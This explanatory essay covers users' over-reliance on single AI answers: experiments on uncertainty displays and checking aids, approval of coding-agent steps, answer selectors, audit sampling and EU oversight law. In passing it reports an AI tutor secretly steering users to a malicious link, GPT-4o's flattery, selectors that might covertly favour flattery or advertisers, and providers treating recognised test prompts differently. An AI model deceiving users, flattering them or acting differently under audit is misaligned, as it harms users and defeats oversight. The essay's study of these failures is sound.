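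The researchers conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, without adding to mental workload. It did significantly better than the "what if" question, but no forcing step did significantly better than the control. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the question about assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than no question (an odds ratio of 0.45). Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although those who answered it had the highest rate of over-reliance.

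A forced step can also direct attention to the wrong place. Xu and colleagues tested a second method, in which the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people for help with the parts it was unsure about. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click on a malicious link, and participants had to judge whether its behaviour was suspicious. The system produced ten smaller questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about the tutor's behaviour. The method's final answer was wrong on every test question about deception.

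### Making checking easier

Making answers easier to check may work better than making people think harder. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

The material people check an answer against also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Some had only the full text, some also had a tool that found relevant passages, and some had an AI-written explanation of whether the text supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with only the full text, and about as well. People with the explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes. A passage lets readers judge the evidence for themselves, without another AI claim to check. Showing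 it under the answer would also save them from clicking through to the source, which few people do when an AI answer only links to its sources.

### Showing how unsure the model is

An assistant can also state its confidence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of doing this with 192 people answering difficult medical questions. Each person saw eight AI responses, four of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole response. Another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red.

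| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole response | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often overall, possibly because shading a few words made the rest look verified. People who saw a score for each step clicked on links about 40% less often than people who saw no scores, and searched the web over 25% less often. They may have felt that the diagram showed the answer had already been checked, even though the scores came from the same model that wrote the answer.

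The model often gave wrong answers high confidence scores, and Villavicencio and colleagues kept these unreliable scores because real systems produce them too. Better scores might have helped more. The traffic light that improved physicians' diagnoses, for example, combined ratings from three different models. Wording may also matter. In earlier research that Villavicencio and colleagues cite, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty.

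### Clarifying questions and rival views

Some assistants ask questions before they answer, which can improve the answer but may also discourage checking. In *Is That Clear?*, participants used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, for example whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. A flawed response might match that preference but recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

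People who answered the questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 80.7 seconds for people who got no questions. They accepted 52% of flawed responses unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct responses, 76% compared with 61%, which is partly reasonable because those responses matched what they had just said they wanted.

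People accepted 60% of responses with a flaw in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with a flaw elsewhere. When an assistant gets a preference right, people seem to assume that it got the related requirements right too. An assistant could counter this by listing each requirement beside the part of the answer that meets it, although the experiment didn't test that.

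Giving rival views in one answer addresses a different problem, that a user may see only the view the model happened to produce. The answer could tell the woman with the loan that paying off everything and paying off half are both defensible. A chatbot that covered several perspectives broadened people's views about ageing, as described earlier. But offering several views also lets people pick the one they already like. One participant who saw ten pieces of advice about work-life balance trusted the larger set more because "I can always find some information that I really approve of".

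### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules on confidence and reliance. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

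Anthropic accepts that people may rely on Claude for things they can't do or check themselves, as they rely on a doctor or an encyclopedia, if they would endorse this on reflection. But it wants their trust to depend on whether the AI is reliable. Most of the interventions above fall short of that standard because they raised or lowered trust in right and wrong answers alike.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had similar rules. OpenAI told its models to express uncertainty when this would, or should, change what the user does, and to take more care when the stakes are high. It ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also asked its models to help people make their own decisions, and late in 2025 it added guidance against encouraging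 emotional reliance.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way. The documents also cover what a model writes, not how many candidate answers users see, which is a product decision.

### Does hedging make answers less useful?

In its ranking, OpenAI recognises that hedging makes right answers less useful. Anthropic likewise lists needless caveats among the signs of an overcautious model. If the woman with the loan gets correct advice surrounded by warnings, she may put off the decision and keep paying interest.

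Whether a hedge is worth that cost depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose hedging lowers the acceptance of wrong answers by Δw and of right answers by Δc, and that accepting a wrong answer costs k times as much as rejecting a right one. Hedging then pays off when

e > Δc / (Δc + k × Δw)

In the experiment with exam problems, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers 11.1 percentage points less often than people who saw only the argument in favour, and right answers 6.3 points less often. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the two-sided version is better only when the AI is wrong more than 36% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to about 5%. These numbers are rough because the experiment was small. The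 calculation also assumes that people gain nothing from an answer they reject. If they check it instead, rejecting a right answer may waste only a few minutes, and the two-sided version is better at lower error rates too.

So the objection is strong against arguing both sides of every routine answer, but much weaker when a mistake could injure someone. Hedging every answer also makes the hedges uninformative. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and attaches a warning to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Then 40% of the answers with a warning are wrong, compared with about 5% of those without one, so a careful reader knows which answers to check. If every answer carries a warning, 10% of them are wrong, which the reader could have assumed without the warning.

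Selective warnings work only if the model is more confident when it is right. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's confidence in right and wrong answers. On a mixed set of questions, the right answer had the higher confidence about 80% of the time. When the model had to judge whether another AI was behaving deceptively, the figure was about 50%, so warnings based on its confidence would have been no better than random ones.

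## What does reliance on the first answer mean for oversight?

Even with warnings, extra answers or forced pauses, users miss many mistakes, so someone else has to look for them too. Providers can watch how users react, or check answers before anyone reads them. Outside auditors can ask an assistant questions and examine its replies. Because users tend to stop at the first answer, a provider learns less from their reactions, and its own checks matter more.

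### The trace of a wrong answer

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 wrong answers. If users accept 80% of them, roughly the rate in the first Pennsylvania experiment, they reject 2,000. If a fifth of those rejections lead to a new request, the logs contain new requests for only 400 of the wrong answers, and the other 9,600 look much like answers that satisfied someone.

The provider also can't easily pick out those 400 requests, because people sometimes ask again after a good answer. Suppose users reject 7.3% of right answers, as in the same experiment, and again send a new request a fifth of the time. The table shows what three imagined assistants would leave in the logs for every million replies:

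| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers accepted | New requests after wrong answers | New requests after right answers | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 2,000 | 13,870 | 1.59% |
| 10% | 80% | 4,000 | 13,140 | 1.71% |
| 10% | 90% | 2,000 | 13,140 | 1.51% |

A low regeneration rate is weak evidence of quality, because doubling the number of mistakes barely changes the rate. The assistant in the last row makes twice as many mistakes as the one in the first row, but it writes more persuasively and gets the fewest requests for a new answer.

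A large provider has enough data to detect even these small differences, but it can't tell from the retry rate alone what caused them. A sudden jump is more useful, because if retries double an hour after a new version goes out, something has probably broken. Retries are also more informative for tasks such as coding, where users can often see the mistakes, than for medical questions.

Providers can have experts grade a random sample of replies instead of depending on users' reactions. If 50 of 1,000 graded replies are wrong, the true error rate is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%. Grading takes experts' time and requires them to read people's conversations. A sample of 1,000 will also usually miss a kind of failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies.

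### Approving an agent's next step

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. The user judges one proposal without seeing alternatives, much like someone reading a single answer. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

Most of what an agent proposes is harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 2 in 100 proposals are harmful, users who reject 7 in 100 could be catching both. If 10 in 100 are harmful, at least 3 get through even when every rejection is correct. And if people reject proposals for reasons unrelated to harm, they approve 93% of the harmful ones. To find out which is happening, a company would need to measure how often users approve actions it knows are harmful. It could do this by planting fake harmful proposals in a test environment, just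 as experimenters plant wrong answers.

Many users stop approving individual steps. In another report from early 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, as long as they can stop the agent before it does something they can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

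Anthropic responded to users getting tired of approving actions by adding a mode in which a classifier makes many of those decisions for them. One piece of software then does the checking that thousands of people used to do separately.

### One step that decides what everyone reads

If most users of a chat assistant read only one answer, a check that decides which answer they see controls nearly everything they read. An assistant that discards a dangerous candidate answer removes it completely, whereas a search engine that moves a dangerous page from first place to tenth leaves it there for anyone who scrolls. If a user regenerates the answer, the new one has to pass the same check. The provider can also add or change a check without retraining the model.

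Suppose an assistant answers 10 million medical questions a day, one answer in 10,000 recommends a dangerous dose, and users accept 80% of those answers. Users would then accept 800 of the 1,000 dangerous answers each day. If a check caught 95% of the dangerous answers before users saw them, 50 would remain and users would accept 40. Without the check, users would have to accept only 4% of the dangerous answers to get the same result. No group in the Pennsylvania experiments came close to a rate that low, even with rewards and feedback.

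The same check can also do harm on a large scale. If it wrongly rejects 0.5% of good answers, about 50,000 people a day get a refusal or a worse reply, and some of them may have needed the answer urgently. If a faulty update disables the check, all 1,000 dangerous answers reach users again on the same day, and those users may have stopped watching for them. Human advisers make mistakes too, but thousands of doctors are unlikely to start recommending the same wrong dose overnight.

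A second check helps only if it catches dangerous answers that the first one misses. Two independent checks that each miss 5% of dangerous answers would together miss 0.25%. If the provider trained both on the same examples, they might miss nearly the same 5%. Trying each update on a small share of users first limits the damage from faults that show up quickly, but it can miss subtler ones, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

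A selector can also have a preference that nobody outside the company knows about. This could happen by accident, since a selector trained on engagement may learn to favour flattery, or the company could do it on purpose. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that OpenAI announced last summer that advertisers could place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. Users can recognise a labelled ad, but they couldn't tell if a selector slightly favoured answers that mention an advertiser, because the model might have written any of those answers anyway. No evidence suggests that OpenAI does this.

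Central control makes most sense when almost everyone agrees which answers are unacceptable and the provider can measure the check's mistakes, as with drug doses. It makes less sense when several good answers exist, as with many questions about taxes or diet. In those cases, the provider would do better to remove only the bad answers and show one of the rest at random.

### How many times should an auditor ask?

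An auditor who asks each question once will miss most occasional failures. If a failure has probability p on each draw, and the draws are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% failure, one draw reveals it 1% of the time, 100 draws 63% of the time and 300 draws 95% of the time. The number of draws rises quickly for rarer failures:

| Chance of failure per answer | Draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
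|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If an auditor samples 300 answers to a question and finds no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%. (In general, n samples without a failure put the rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.) But if a million people asked that question, a rate just below 1% could still mean almost 10,000 bad answers.

Auditors also have to decide how to divide their draws between questions. Asking 300 different questions once each gives a good estimate of the overall failure rate. But if 3 answers are wrong, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant always fails on those 3 questions or fails 1% of the time on all 300. If the auditor asks those 3 questions ten more times each, an assistant that always fails on them will give 30 more wrong answers, while one that fails 1% of the time will probably give none.

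A single round of queries can be an unreliable way to audit answer engines, which search the web and write an answer with citations. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent 200 queries on each of three topics (bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins) to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini. He repeated this daily for nine days, and also at ten-minute intervals. The cited pages changed little, so most of the variation in citations came from the engines.

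In one sample of SearchGPT's answers about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World about 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). Sielinski concludes that the sample can't show which site SearchGPT cites more. Overlapping intervals don't always rule out a real difference, but a rough calculation from these two gives p = 0.09, which supports his caution. The rankings also changed between samples, even among the most cited sites.

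Even 200 answers may therefore not be enough to compare two sources, let alone to find a rare and dangerous recommendation. Sielinski also found signs that SearchGPT's citations shifted during a batch, perhaps because similar queries came one after another. If so, the intervals understate the uncertainty, and auditors should shuffle their questions. His queries came from ChatGPT, so they may differ from what people ask.

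Repeated sampling can be used to count failures only after someone has defined what a failure is. In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people, mostly doctoral students, researchers and industry experts, to compare an answer engine with Google. The participants asked each one technical questions from their own fields and slanted questions such as "Why should zoos exist?" All 21 complained that the answers lacked detail, 19 that they were one-sided, and 16 that they sounded too confident. One noticed that an answer agreed with the slant of the question even though its sources discussed both sides.

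An automated count of citations would have missed that. But each participant used only one of three engines and had time for about six technical questions, so the study can't measure how often such answers occur. The engines have also changed since. Experts could describe the faults to look for, and repeated sampling could measure how common they are.

### Records of the answers nobody saw

Sampling a model's answers shows an auditor what reaches users, but not which drafts were rejected. Suppose an auditor asks the question about the $10,000 loan 1,000 times, and 34% of the answers recommend paying off half. The model may give that advice in 34% of its drafts, with one draft shown at random. Or it may give it in only 10% of its drafts, while a best-of-4 selector picks it whenever it appears (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%). The auditor would see the same share of answers in both cases, so they couldn't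 tell whether the selector was favoring that advice.

Filters and routing cause similar problems. A vague answer may be the best the model could write, a replacement for one that a filter blocked, or the output of a weaker model. Auditors may also get different treatment from ordinary users. Some of Anthropic's safeguards, for example, use trust signals about an account, so a new account that sends 3,000 identical questions may not get typical replies.

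To answer these questions, auditors would need the rejected candidates, their scores, the version of the selector, and any filtering or routing decisions. They would also need to know what the provider trained the selector to reward and told it to avoid. If the provider draws a single reply at random, there are no rejected candidates, and auditors need only the model version and sampling settings.

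Storing the rejected answers would cost little. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. Keeping three rejected candidates of about 2,000 characters for each prompt would take roughly 15 terabytes a day, which fits on one large hard drive. Storing hidden reasoning as well could multiply that several times, but auditors don't need every record. Keeping one request in 1,000 would still give them 2.5 million a day.

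Privacy is a bigger obstacle. Rejected candidates can contain what users wrote about their health or marriage, and guesses about users that were never shown to them. Some also contain dangerous instructions that a filter removed, which a leak could expose. Anyone who learns the selection rules in detail could write web pages to exploit them.

Auditors could avoid most of the privacy problem by sending invented prompts and asking the provider to keep full records only for those. However, a company that can recognise test prompts could treat them differently, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Keeping records of a small random sample of real requests as well would make this harder to hide. The provider could let auditors examine the sample only on its own secure systems and delete it after a few months. The remaining privacy risk seems worth taking for an assistant with hundreds of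 millions of users, but probably not for a small company that shows the first reply its model generates.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. Companies that supply these systems must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output.

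These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. High-risk systems built into other products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.

Even then, Article 14 will not cover most chatbot answers. The stand-alone category includes AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. If a bank used AI to decide whether the woman with the loan could borrow more, its staff would have to be able to oversee the system. The rule would not normally cover a general assistant that advised her to keep her savings, although she has less expertise than the bank's staff and nobody to review her decision.

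Awareness may not protect people much, since flawed advice lowered the scores of even the physicians in Pakistan who had AI training. Article 14 sets no target for how many wrong outputs overseers must catch. Regulators could ask for better evidence, such as tests in which a company plants known errors and counts how many its staff notice.

### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how online services order and recommend content, and its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

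Lawyers had disagreed about whether ChatGPT fits the Act's definition of a search engine. The Act, as published by the Council of the EU, defines one as an intermediary service that searches, in principle, all websites and "returns results in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a generated answer is such a format. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted by Tech Policy Press, doubted that ChatGPT was an intermediary, because it doesn't seem to transmit, temporarily store or host other people's information in the way the Act describes. The Commission took the broader view. According to Search Engine Journal, its reasons included ChatGPT's ability to answer questions.

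The designation may not cover ordinary conversation. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the rules, but a discussion about whom to vote for may not. Yet which answer is shown probably matters more in the discussion, because a list of candidates is easy to check and should be much the same every time. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the rules could still reach such discussions, because OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", which could include the chat function.

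The August announcement doesn't mention Claude or the Gemini app. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing already had the same designation. AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's access rights for researchers to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news publishers.

### Rules for ranking, applied to one answer

Some of the DSA's duties suit a single generated answer much better than others:

| Duty | Does it apply to very large search engines? | How well it fits a single answer |
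|---|---|---|
| Explain the main ranking criteria in the terms and conditions (Article 27) | No | Well, because a provider could state what its selector rewards |
| Offer an option without profiling (Article 38) | Yes | Partly, because everyone could still get answers from a selector with the same hidden preference |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Yes | Well, because the duty covers any relevant algorithmic system |
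| Pay for an independent audit every year (Article 37) | Yes | Well, if the auditors sample repeatedly |
| Give approved researchers data (Article 40) | Yes | Only as far as the provider has kept the data |

Users would learn the most about output selection from the duty to explain ranking criteria in terms and conditions, but the law firm Freshfields notes that this duty doesn't apply to search engines. Platforms must explain their criteria, but the rule doesn't require them to say how much weight each one has.

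Article 38, as worded in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, does require search engines to offer an option without profiling. For ChatGPT, this might mean answers that don't use stored information about the user. But the duty applies only to "recommender systems", which the Act defines as systems that suggest information or determine the order or prominence of what a service displays. Choosing which websites to cite fits that definition fairly well. Best-of-N fits less well because the service never displays the rejected candidates, although one could argue that it "suggests" the selected answer.

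The duty to assess risks avoids this problem of definition because it applies whether or not OpenAI's algorithms rank anything. The company has to consider their effects on elections, public health, consumer protection and other listed interests. It must also do so before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks, which could include a new selector. The $400 mistake about one woman's loan is hardly a systemic risk, but the same mistake in thousands of answers might be. OpenAI writes the assessment itself, so its reliability depends largely on whether the yearly auditors test the company's claims with enough draws.

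Researchers without special approval have a right to data that anyone can see on the service. That works for a ranked list, since many people see similar results, but most ChatGPT answers appear in private conversations. Approved researchers can request more, although a company may ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or covers data the company doesn't have.

Slow investigations make missing data more likely. Verfassungsblog estimates that investigations under the DSA usually take 18 to 24 months, while OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o after three days. A company could deploy and withdraw a faulty selector just as quickly. The DSA requires companies to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years, but it doesn't clearly require them to keep rejected answers.
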